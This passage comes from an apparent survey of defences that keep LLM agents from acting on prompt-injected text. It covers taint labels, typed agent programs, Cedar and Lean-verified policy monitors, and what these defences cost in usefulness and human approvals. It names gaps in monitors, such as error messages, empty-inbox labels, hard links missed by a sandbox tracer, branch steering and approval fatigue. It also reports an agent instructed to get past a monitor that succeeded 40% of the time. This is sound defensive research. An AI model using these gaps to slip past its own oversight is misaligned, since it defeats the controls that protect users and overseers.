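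This proof holds even if the model samples its words at random, as long as the random numbers do not depend on untrusted data. Determinism matters for the stronger claim that changing the emails never changes the payments, and Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model when they state their security guarantee. If the model samples at random, the stronger claim has to be about probabilities instead.

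### How errors and blocked calls carry influence

Error messages can enter the context without passing through the labelled steps. Suppose `read_email` crashes on a damaged attachment, and the surrounding program adds the error message to the context without changing the label. The message quotes the attachment's file name, which an attacker chose. The model has now read the attacker's text, but the context label is still $T$, so the monitor will allow a payment.

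A stranger can influence an action without writing any text. Suppose `read_email` labels its result $U$ if it finds an email, but labels "no messages" $T$. The user asks the assistant to check the inbox and then pay the office rent. If the inbox is empty, the assistant pays. If a stranger has sent even a blank email, the label is $U$ and the monitor blocks the payment, so the stranger can stop the rent payment. `read_email` should label every result $U$, including "no messages", because strangers control whether the inbox is empty.

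A blocked call can also influence what the agent does next. Garby and colleagues point out that each new program in CaMeL's retry loop starts without labels, even though it depends on the errors from earlier attempts. CaMeL censors those errors to reduce the leak, but this has no formal guarantee.

Their own agent, Randori, writes and repairs its program using artificial data instead of the real accounts and files, so the errors it learns from contain nothing an attacker wrote. Only the finished program runs on the real data.

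### Programs with labels in their types

Schneider's limits apply to a monitor that has no information about what comes next. If the agent writes a program, a checker can examine the whole program before any of it runs. In the system that Zhou and colleagues describe, this checker is the type system of the programming language Haskell. A Haskell type describes both the kind of value an expression produces and the effects it may have, such as writing a file.

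The developer's code calls a function named `agent` and specifies the type of program it must return. The model writes a program, and the type checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model sees the error and tries again. No tool has run at that point. For the bookkeeping assistant, the developer might provide these functions:

```
readEmail          :: PayIO Text
readSupplierLedger :: Supplier -> PayIO (Trusted Account)
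pay                :: Trusted Account -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

The first line means that `readEmail` produces ordinary text. The last means that `pay` needs a `Trusted Account` and an amount. The library hides the means of creating a `Trusted Account`, so the model's program can get one only from the ledger. If the program passes `pay` an account number from an email, the checker rejects the program because the types do not match. The type `PayIO` allows only these operations, so the program also cannot bypass `pay` by connecting to the bank directly.

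Zhou and colleagues tested this design on an agent that writes bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. That agent produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

Some labels are unknown until the program runs, such as when it chooses which web page to fetch based on an earlier search. For these cases, Zhou and colleagues use LIO, an existing Haskell library that updates a label as the program reads and stops the program before a forbidden write. The type checker therefore confirms before the run that the program uses only permitted operations, and LIO checks during the run where the data came from. After a type error, the agent normally only has to try again. The agents averaged 0.13 retries per run, and 7 of 2,688 runs used up all their retries. An LIO error, however, stops a program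 that may already have taken some actions.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs still holds when those programs call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that asks the model for code, type-checks the code and runs it. Because that code may call further agents, the proof uses induction on the nesting depth of the calls. The new program has the same type and produces the same traces as the original, so the property carries over. The result also covers properties of sets of traces, such as noninterference, if the type system guarantees them.

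The theorem extends existing guarantees to agents without adding new ones, so it depends on Haskell and LIO being sound. One important advantage over CaMeL's design is that the developer's own code, including the retry loop, is in the same language and has to pass the same checks.

To test the implementation, Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case. Whenever an agent read text containing an injection, they replaced its entire prompt with that text, leaving it only the attacker's instructions to follow. None of the 735 injections succeeded against any of the four models with the policies on, compared with between 114 and 310 with the policies off.

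### Asking a solver about the policy

A monitor that works correctly will still enforce a mistaken policy. A developer can look for such mistakes with an automated solver if the policy is written in a language simple enough to translate into logic. Amazon Web Services designed its policy language, Cedar, to make this possible. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

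Suppose the firm has written these two rules:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.accountTrusted && context.amount <= 2000 };

permit(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount <= 50 };
```

The firm added the second rule so that the assistant could pay small charges such as postage. Can any allowed payment have an untrusted account number? Let $a$ mean that the account number is trusted, and let $n$ be the amount in euros. The solver looks for values that make this formula true:

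$$\bigl((a \wedge n \le 2000) \vee n \le 50\bigr) \wedge \neg a.$$

The first rule requires $a$, so it cannot apply when $\neg a$ holds, but the second can. The solver might return $a = \text{false}$ and $n = 50$: an attacker could collect €50 at a time. The firm then adds a third rule:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.accountTrusted };
```

The formula becomes

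$$\bigl((a \wedge n \le 2000) \vee n \le 50\bigr) \wedge a \wedge \neg a.$$

No values can satisfy both $a$ and $\neg a$, so the answer is now no for every possible request. Testing could never cover every amount.

Cedar's developers have also modelled the language in the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved, for example, that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit`. The engine that customers use is a separate program written in Rust. The developers test whether it matches the model by running both on many random inputs and comparing the answers.

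The solver takes `accountTrusted` as given, so it cannot detect a wrong label. It also analyses one request at a time. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it cannot enforce a daily limit on payments unless the surrounding program supplies the running total.

Sistla and colleagues ask questions about whole runs instead. A query in Tether consists of a policy, a starting state and a description of a bad state. The answer is either a proof that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, reaches the bad state, or a sequence that does. A language model writes the proof or finds the sequence, and Lean checks it, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false theorem. Sistla and colleagues used Tether to prove seven properties of a 24-rule policy. One, an instance of the rule about untrusted information, is that once the agent has read untrusted data, the monitor denies every attempt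 to gain administrator privileges.

### Machine-checked agent runtimes

Several 2026 papers use Lean to prove properties of the software that runs or supervises an agent. Garby and colleagues go furthest, because their theorems cover the interpreter that actually calls the model. To reason about random replies, they treat the model's reply to every possible conversation as if it had been drawn in advance. They then prove that the interpreter, given these replies, produces exactly the distribution of results given by the language's definition. In a live run, the replies come from network requests to the model instead, and the theorem assumes that they follow a fixed distribution.

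Sankar and colleagues define what a LeanGuard policy means separately from the code that enforces it, and prove that the code always matches the definition. The proof covers missing information. If the record of disputes fails to load, a rule such as "pay unless the invoice is in dispute" could allow a payment, so LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and denies the call.

On customer-service tasks, agents without LeanGuard carried out at least 33 calls that its policy forbids. Agents with LeanGuard requested 1,702 forbidden calls, and it blocked all of them before they ran. On a separate attack benchmark, in a deployment with no permission to change data, direct prompt injections still succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. The theorem covers only calls that the policy denies, so an attack can still succeed through a permitted call or through the text the agent writes.

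Two other systems deal with memory and permissions. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either text the user typed or a value the user approved for that tool. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, includes proofs about some of the functions in the deployed program and other proofs about companion models of that program.

| System | What Lean checks | What remains outside the proofs |
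|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues | Noninterference for every program in their language, and the interpreter that runs them | The model's server, the network and real external tools |
| LeanGuard | That the decision code matches the policy's definition | The code that reads facts from the database, and whether the policy is the right one |
| Tether | How the monitor combines rules, and seven properties of one policy | The code that works out what a command does |
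| PerMIT | Where the arguments of sensitive calls come from, for a single user | The source labels, and whether the screen shows the true value |
| *Agenra* | Some deployed functions and some companion models | Tool declarations, the compiler and any hidden effects of tools |

Lean can check that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what the developer wants. When an agent copies a file in Tether, the copy's label depends on the original file and the destination folder, but not on the context label. Suppose a stranger's email leads the agent to replace this year's supplier list with last year's. Both lists are trusted, so the result stays trusted, even though a stranger caused the change. The induction proof for the taint-tracking loop would not apply here, because the copy step should also join the context label but does not. A policy can compensate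 by checking the context before each copy. Sistla and colleagues' policy has such a rule, but exempts destinations that hold only public or internal data.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents with eleven security invariants, and supports each with an informal argument of a sentence or two. The paper acknowledges that nobody has checked these arguments mechanically and leaves that to later work.

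Some of the invariants should be easy to prove. For example, AgentKernel gives an agent only the permissions that all applicable policies allow, so adding a policy can never add permissions. Another invariant is that getting past one input filter does not help an attacker get past the others, because the filters look at different features. This is a prediction about attackers, and a single well-written email might get past all the filters.

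The invariant closest to taint tracking concerns memory. To avoid marking everything from a session as untrusted, AgentKernel identifies which parts of the session support each saved item and labels the item using only those parts. Zou and colleagues concede that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundaries between parts, so that an item is labelled as more trustworthy than it is. A proof in Lean would either fail at this step or have to assume that the system always identifies the right parts. As a fallback, they separately limit what each tool can do to the computer, but that would not stop a permitted payment tool from paying the wrong account.

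### From the proved model to the deployed program

The best-known precedent for proving such a property of real code is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs on the same machine from one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a mathematical specification describes. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, with about 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and methods.

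In 2011 the project's researchers proved an integrity theorem, under which a program running on seL4 can change only the data that the system's access policy lets it change. They proved it for the specification, and it also holds for the C code because the earlier result showed that every run of the code matches a run of the specification. The same argument does not work in general for noninterference, because code may use only some of the runs its specification allows, and which ones it uses can reveal information.

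The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler. The integrity theorem also takes the access policy as given. An agent developer could use a kernel like seL4 to stop an agent from altering its monitor or reaching the network by another route. But the kernel has no information about who wrote an email, so it could not tell a payment based on the ledger from one based on a forgery.

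Machine-checked proofs now take much less human effort to write. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how a language model, with human guidance, wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one part of a compiler in about 96 hours. The model followed the method of an earlier proof of about 4,200 lines, which had taken human experts several months. Proving a monitor's code correct may soon be routine, but faster proofs will not show whether a payment tool reads only what it declares, or whether the agent has another route to the bank.

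*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes confidence that a theorem follows from its definitions, which Lean can check, from confidence that the deployed system fits those definitions, which rests on stated assumptions.

Tether shows how much can depend on those assumptions. Its proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy this file" or "upload this file", but an agent types ordinary commands. A separate program, Isolate, runs each command in a sandbox, observes the requests it makes to the operating system, and translates them into abstract actions. If Isolate misses an action, the monitor applies its proved rules to an incomplete description of the command.

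Sistla and colleagues therefore tested Isolate with random chains of file operations. They carried out each chain using randomly chosen commands, then compared the labels the monitor computed with the correct ones. They also told an agent to get past the monitor in ten tasks, such as sending a secret file to an outside server. 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded against the first version. One gap was that Isolate missed hard links, which give a single file two names. After the researchers fixed the gaps they found, the third version stopped every attack.

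## What does the rule cost in usefulness?

Some tasks require an agent to do what the rule forbids. If a user tells the bookkeeping assistant to do whatever a supplier asks for in a letter, the assistant's actions depend on untrusted text. A monitor that enforces the rule has to block any resulting high-impact actions or ask someone to approve them, even when the supplier is honest. The overall loss of usefulness depends mainly on how many tasks are like this and how well the model can work with data it isn't allowed to see.

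### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues define the difference formally. A task consists of a user's request, a set of tools, and a set $D$ of states that the stored data might be in. For each state $d$, let $S(d)$ be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final answer, that would complete the task. The task is *data-independent* if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

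which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. Otherwise the task is *data-dependent*. A call can refer to an earlier result by name, so "send `#emails`" counts as the same call whichever emails have arrived.

| Task | Tool calls | Type | Must the planner read the emails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the latest three emails to a colleague | Read the emails, then send them | Data-independent | No, it can pass them on in a hidden variable |
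| Send a colleague a summary of them | Read the emails, query the quarantined model, then send its answer | Data-independent | No, the quarantined model reads them |
| Carry out the to-do list in the latest email | Read the email, then do whatever the list says | Data-dependent | Yes |

A yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model is enough for some data-dependent tasks, such as creating a calendar event if any email contains a meeting request. This works when someone can list the possible next steps in advance, but a to-do list could contain almost any task.

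A strict version of the rule can block even a data-independent task. For example, a policy that requires every argument to be trusted would block forwarding an email, because the forwarded message contains untrusted text. The completion rates for FIDES are for more lenient policies, which mostly check the decision to make a call but not the call's arguments.

About a fifth of the 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark are data-dependent by one classification. The share is 5% in the office setting and 10% in travel, but 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

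### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and a basic agent on AgentDojo with no attacks, testing each with the policy enforced and with the checks switched off. The table gives completion rates averaged over the four settings.

| Agent | Policy enforced | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES | No | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, with a context label | Yes | 41.9% | 44.4% |
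| FIDES | Yes | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Under the same policy, FIDES has a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o, and about 16 points higher with o1. It achieves this by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. Its completion rate is still about 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's with GPT-4o, and 23 points lower with o1.

Part of this loss comes from making the planner work with hidden variables, rather than from blocked calls. With the checks off, FIDES's task completion rate on GPT-4o is still 23.7 percentage points lower than the basic agent's. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables' names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the context label. With o1, this gap shrinks to 6.3 points.

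Enforcing the policy lowers FIDES's average by another 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. The loss is probably larger with o1 because the stronger model can complete more data-dependent tasks without the policy, which leaves more for the policy to block. Better models can therefore reduce the first part of the loss without reducing the part caused by enforcement. If FIDES completed every data-independent task and no others, its average would be about 75%.

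The loss of usefulness also depends on which actions the policy restricts. In the travel setting, many tools could run in an untrusted context as long as they leaked no private data. With GPT-4o, the basic agent with a context label completed 73% of tasks in this setting, compared with 41% for FIDES, which had to manage hidden variables for little benefit.

### Plans written before the data arrives

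SPA and CaMeL give up more flexibility because their planners finish writing their plans before any data arrives. *SPA* reports results for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model newer than GPT-4o and o1. With this model, SPA completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks when the label checks were off and 29.0% when they were on. The rates were 62.5% and 35.3% on AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each task into several successive requests. On AgentDojo, the checks rejected about 53% of runs before any tool ran, usually because a plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a tool that required trusted inputs.

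These losses are partly due to SPA's stricter policy, which, unlike the ones tested with FIDES, also checks the inputs to each protected tool. AgentDojo captures little of the benefit of these checks, because its attacks work by giving the agent instructions, which an agent following a plan written in advance ignores anyway. Without the checks, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded against SPA, so on this benchmark the checks lower completion by 24 points to stop four attacks. The checks also guard against data that is wrong but contains no instructions, such as an invoice with the wrong account number.

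Hiding tool descriptions from the planner reduced usefulness even more. SPA then completed only 14.1% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 6.7% with them. The rates were low because, in about three-quarters of runs, SPA could not match the capabilities in the plan to the installed tools.

CaMeL performs well on AgentDojo, but most AgentDojo tasks suit a program written in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only six of the 97 tasks as needing the agent to revise its plan, which is a narrower test than the definition of data dependence. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all need revision. Each task also includes at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison:

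| Model | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but that is not surprising for an agent that completed nothing.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) argues that CaMeL's cost is likely to fall as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems right for tasks where the model writes a faulty program or overlooks a foreseeable case. The argument is less convincing for the AgentDyn tasks, because even an excellent planner cannot write steps that depend on the contents of a page that hasn't been opened yet.

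Longer tasks make the problem worse. AgentDojo tasks take about 3.5 steps on average and AgentDyn tasks about 7. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in groups of agents that pass results to one another. The simulation, which contains no language model, generates random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls, gives some calls a restrictive label, and measures the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it. In most of the agent layouts tested, the longer the task, the further the label spread beyond what the task required.

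Dividing the work among more agents helped, because each agent has its own context. But if every agent can message every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Concentrating the restricted calls in a few agents also helped. The firm could, for example, have one agent read the inbox and another make payments. Even the best arrangement left a substantial loss, since any agent that needs a labelled result takes on that result's label. The simulation has no quarantined model and no way to remove a label, so its results apply to an unusually rigid system.

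Filters that search for injected instructions can reduce usefulness just as much, and they offer no guarantees. According to *AutoDojo*, the PIGuard filter reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's completion rate on AgentDojo from 89.5% to 54.4% when there were no attacks. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed 10% of tasks with the same filter, because the filter could not distinguish useful third-party instructions from malicious ones.

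### Counting approvals

In the AgentDyn tests, Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. The unprotected GPT-4o agent's 53.3% completion rate is therefore for an agent that can send money or delete files without asking anyone, which many firms would not allow.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair. It counts a protected agent's task as a failure if the monitor blocks a call, so the agent has to finish without human help. The unprotected agent gets credit for every task it completes, although in practice someone would have to approve its high-impact calls. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks for approval before any tool call that does more than read.

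They therefore measure completion and approvals together. Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of calls in the trace $\tau_i$ of task $i$ that need approval. For an unprotected agent, this is every high-impact call. For an agent with labels, it is only the calls that break the policy. If $C$ is the set of completed tasks out of $n$, then

$$\text{approval load}=\sum_{i\in C} v(\tau_i), \qquad \text{TCR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i\in C : v(\tau_i)\le k\,\}\bigr|.$$

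The task completion rate at $k$ (TCR@$k$) is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each. TCR@0 is the share completed without any approvals, and TCR@∞ allows as many as necessary.

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant attempts five tasks in separate sessions, and the firm treats payments and messages to outsiders as high-impact:

| Task | Completed | Approvals without labels | Approvals with labels |
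|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the office rent using the ledger | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise a newsletter for the user | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Forward today's invoices to an outside accountant | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Make the three payments listed in an email | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Settle a disputed invoice | No | 2 | 2 |

The last task does not count towards the approval load because the assistant never finishes it. Without labels, the load is $1+0+1+3=5$. Only the newsletter task needs no approval, so TCR@0 is $1/5=20\%$. TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@3 is 80%. With labels, the load falls to 3. Three tasks need no approval, so TCR@0 rises to $3/5=60\%$, while TCR@3 stays at 80%.

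When neither assistant may ask for approval, labels raise the task completion rate (TCR@0) from 20% to 60%. The usual comparison would make labels appear to reduce completion by 20 points, because it sets the protected assistant's TCR@0 of 60% against the unprotected assistant's TCR@∞ of 80%, which allows unlimited approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo under these measures, assuming a human would approve every request in a run without attacks. PRUDENTIA is their own agent, built on FIDES.

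| Agent | o3-mini: TCR@0 | o3-mini: load | o4-mini: TCR@0 | o4-mini: load | GPT-5: TCR@0 | GPT-5: load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 | 32.8% | 48.6 | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 | 42.5% | 34.6 | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 | 53.2% | 36.8 | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 16.4 | 59.4% | 19.2 | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The paper's text reports gaps in TCR@0 of 9.7 points between the first and second agents and 10.7 points between the second and third. These match the o4-mini results. With o3-mini, the gaps are 11.2 and 14.6 points.

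With o3-mini, adding labels to the basic agent cut its approval load by about a third without changing the tasks it completed. FIDES raised TCR@0 with every model. With o4-mini and GPT-5, it completed more tasks than the basic agent with labels but needed slightly more approvals in total.

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table, but with GPT-5 the rule already made little difference to the number of tasks completed on this benchmark. PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, while the basic agent completed 72.3% with unlimited approvals. This result does not carry over to jobs made up mostly of data-dependent tasks, such as those in AgentDyn.

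The approval load is meaningful only alongside the completion rate, because an agent can reduce its load by failing more tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of only 7.8, but its completion rate (TCR@∞) was 56.3%, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent.

The argument about fairness also assumes that people approve calls only to guard against attacks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels cannot replace a human who checks for the model's own mistakes. If the bookkeeper would check each payment anyway in case the assistant had misread an amount, the labels would save her no work.

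### Planning with the policy in view

PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES comes from the information its planner has. A FIDES planner isn't given the policy, so it may open an email without any indication that doing so will block a later payment. In PRUDENTIA, each tool's description includes its policy, and the planner keeps track of its own context label. Before it opens a hidden variable, it is supposed to call a `plan` tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

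This can help the agent order its steps better. If the user asks for a summary of a newsletter and a rent payment, the planner can pay the rent first and open the newsletter afterwards. The planner can also recognise when opening a variable will do no harm. In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link. The planner noted that neither request needed a restricted call, so it opened the calendar entries and an email without asking for approval.

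Sometimes the planner needs to read untrusted text and then take many restricted actions. If an email lists ten such actions, FIDES would need ten approvals. With PRUDENTIA, the user can instead vouch for the email once, before the planner opens it. On data-dependent tasks, this option reduced the approval load by a factor of up to 2.5.

None of this weakens enforcement, because the monitor still checks every call. If the planner misunderstands the policy, it makes a call that gets blocked or a request that wasn't needed. But the planner has to be good enough to use the extra information. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both TCR@0 (42.5% against 50.3%) and approval load (23.8 against 7.8).

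The results on WASP, the benchmark for browser agents, look even better. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals with any of the four models tested, while the basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 per task on average. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks in every case. With o3-mini on the simulated Reddit site, for example, it completed 58.3% of tasks and the basic agent completed 25.0%, because the attacks often diverted the basic agent from its task.

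However, both of WASP's user tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one, are data-independent. Upvoting the most helpful reply would be a much harder task, because the planner would need information from text that strangers wrote.

### Stopping the agent without hijacking it

An attacker may want only to stop the agent from working. In the plain taint-tracking loop, one untrusted email in the context blocks every later payment in that session. The email does not have to contain instructions or fool the model. The attack works every time because the monitor is working as designed.

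Attack benchmarks are a poor way to measure how much usefulness an agent loses under the rule. Under attack, FIDES with GPT-4o completed an average of 50.2% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.0% without attacks. The unprotected basic agent fell from 84.3% to 72.0%. FIDES's score barely changed because Costa and colleagues labelled whole fields in advance, so the body of every email was untrusted whether or not it contained an attack. The attacker's text did not change any labels, and the 50.0% already reflected the disruption from treating the inbox as untrusted.

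An attacker has more control if the label depends on what the inbox contains, because a stranger's blank email can then stop the rent payment. Labelling every inbox result as untrusted removes that control, but it also blocks such payments when nobody is attacking. A tool that returns only verified staff emails would avoid both problems, provided that the task needs nothing from outsiders.

Hiding untrusted results in variables also helps, because the attacker then has to get the planner to open the email. In the password-reset run, the planner opened the email because the quarantined model failed to extract the link. An attacker could try to cause this failure with text that confuses the quarantined model. If the planner then opened the email without the user's endorsement, later payments would need approval, which would create work for the bookkeeper even if the assistant kept running.

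Filters have the same weakness. PromptGuard2 discards a tool's entire output if it detects an injection. On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o agent with PromptGuard2 completed 60.0% of tasks when there was no attack and 20.8% when there was. The rate fell because the discarded outputs often contained information the agent needed.

### Tokens, time and policy writing

Completion rates also leave out the cost of running the agent. Quarantined queries and planning steps add calls to the model, and the longer instructions add tokens to each call. Kolluri and colleagues estimate these costs for AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, in US cents per task:

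| Setting | Basic with labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Slack | 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Travel | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Office | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

PRUDENTIA costs about four to ten times as much as the basic agent with labels, but less than seven cents per task. An approval that takes half a minute of an employee's time at €24 an hour costs 20 cents, so the extra tokens could easily save money if they avoided an approval. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce the token costs.

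Delay may be a bigger problem. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured several defences on AgentDojo under attack and found that CaMeL took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. The undefended agents took roughly 11 to 14 seconds per task, which implies that CaMeL took from about two minutes to more than twenty. That could be acceptable for an overnight batch of invoices, but not for an assistant that someone is waiting for.

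Someone also has to write the policies. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can decide once which permissions it needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and can change during the work, so the right permissions change too. Reliably translating each request into precise rules is an unsolved problem, and an administrator who makes the rules too permissive removes the protection.

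Coarse policies take much less work to write. In the FIDES tests, three general policies covered the 27 restricted tools. But coarse policies can block tasks or leave gaps in protection, such as the unchecked account number in a payment.

Developers can also have software set the permissions. As a task proceeds, Progent, one of the defences that Li and colleagues tested, updates its rules about which tools the agent may use. It works well on AgentDojo, where an agent has about 20 tools. On AgentDyn, where an agent has about 33, agents using Progent completed 6.7% of tasks with GPT-4o, about an eighth of the rate without a defence, and 25.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about half the rate without one. Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes about permissions accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

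## When may untrusted information be let through?

The bookkeeping assistant must use the amount from an untrusted email to pay the supplier's €1,840 invoice. A useful agent therefore needs exceptions to the rule. Each exception replaces the invariant with a weaker one, and a developer who adds an exception should be able to state what still holds in every run.

| Exception | What gets through | What still holds in every run | Harm that remains |
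|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an action | One exact tool call | Untrusted text drives no other high-impact call | The person approves a hostile call |
| Endorsement of data | Everything in the chosen text | No other untrusted text drives a high-impact call | The text contains something the person missed |
| Limited answer | One choice from a fixed list | Untrusted text cannot add a choice | The attacker picks the wrong choice |
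| Capped argument | Any amount up to a cap | The account is trusted and the amount is within the cap | Overpayment, perhaps many times |
| Corroboration | A value that matches a trusted record | The payment agrees with the record | The record is wrong, or the payment comes at the wrong time |
| Learned judgement | Whatever a trained model accepts | Only the fixed rules around the model | Any call the model misjudges |

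### Approving an action or endorsing data

The bookkeeper can approve a single tool call, such as "pay €1,840 to this account". She can also endorse a piece of data, which means deciding to treat it as trusted for a stated purpose.

An email with a to-do list of ten restricted actions needs either ten approvals or one endorsement, as Kolluri and colleagues point out.

Suppose the ninth item is a hostile request to change a supplier's bank details. With separate approvals, the bookkeeper sees that call on its own, including the new account number, and can refuse it while approving the other nine. With a single endorsement, she sees only the email, and if she skims past the ninth item, the monitor will let the call run without prompting her again.

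PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built, relabels the whole email as trusted. An instruction in the small print at the bottom could then cause any high-impact call later in the session, including one unrelated to the ten items on the list. A narrower endorsement would cover one value for one use, such as the amount on a specific invoice for a specific payment.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against a matching feature for secrecy, which would have let the user release a private document for all later calls with a single approval. They argue that whether private information should be shared depends heavily on the situation, so users should approve each call. Whether to endorse information also largely depends on the situation, since a supplier's email may be a reasonable source for an amount but a poor one for an account number.

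### How carefully people read approval requests

Both exceptions assume that somebody reads the request. The largest test of this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in its coding agent, so the company had an interest in the result. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

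The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. But the company's usage data supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This mildly supports asking one substantial question instead of ten routine ones, but people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

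In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the agent asked about. The study had no attacker, and some of these actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, this is evidence that people who can set a firm rule in advance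 may not do so.

Attackers can also make a hostile action look like part of the task. In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), simulated users approved 73.5% to 83.3% of such actions, and three real participants approved 68.5% to 77.1%. Asking the user made the attacks more successful, because a "yes" gave the agent another reason to go ahead. For GPT-5.1 on a simulated Reddit site, the attack success rate rose from 21.2% to 42.4%.

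User approval can fail partly because the request may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

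Long records of approvals are weak evidence that anyone judged the actions safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless.

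### Answers from a fixed list

An agent can learn something from an email without asking anyone if the answer it receives is limited. The quarantined model reads the email, and ordinary code restricts its reply to yes or no, or to one item on a list. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues label each answer with its type as well as its integrity. They rank the types by how much information each can carry. Yes-or-no answers carry the least, followed by list choices and then free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer in a high-impact call but block untrusted free text.

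A choice among $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Suppose the quarantined model sorts ten emails into "invoice", "reminder" or "other". Each answer carries up to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and together they carry

$$10 \times \log_2 3 = \log_2 3^{10} = \log_2 59{,}049 \approx 15.8 \text{ bits}.$$

An attacker who wrote all ten emails could choose among 59,049 sequences of answers, but none of them contains a fourth category or an account number.

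But a single bit is enough to choose a harmful branch. Suppose the assistant's plan is to ask whether a supplier has closed and, if so, delete it from the ledger. A forged email can produce a false "yes" and cause the assistant to delete the supplier. *Trident* calls this branch steering. A developer who allows limited answers has to check that every branch would be acceptable to the firm, even if the answer that led to it is false.

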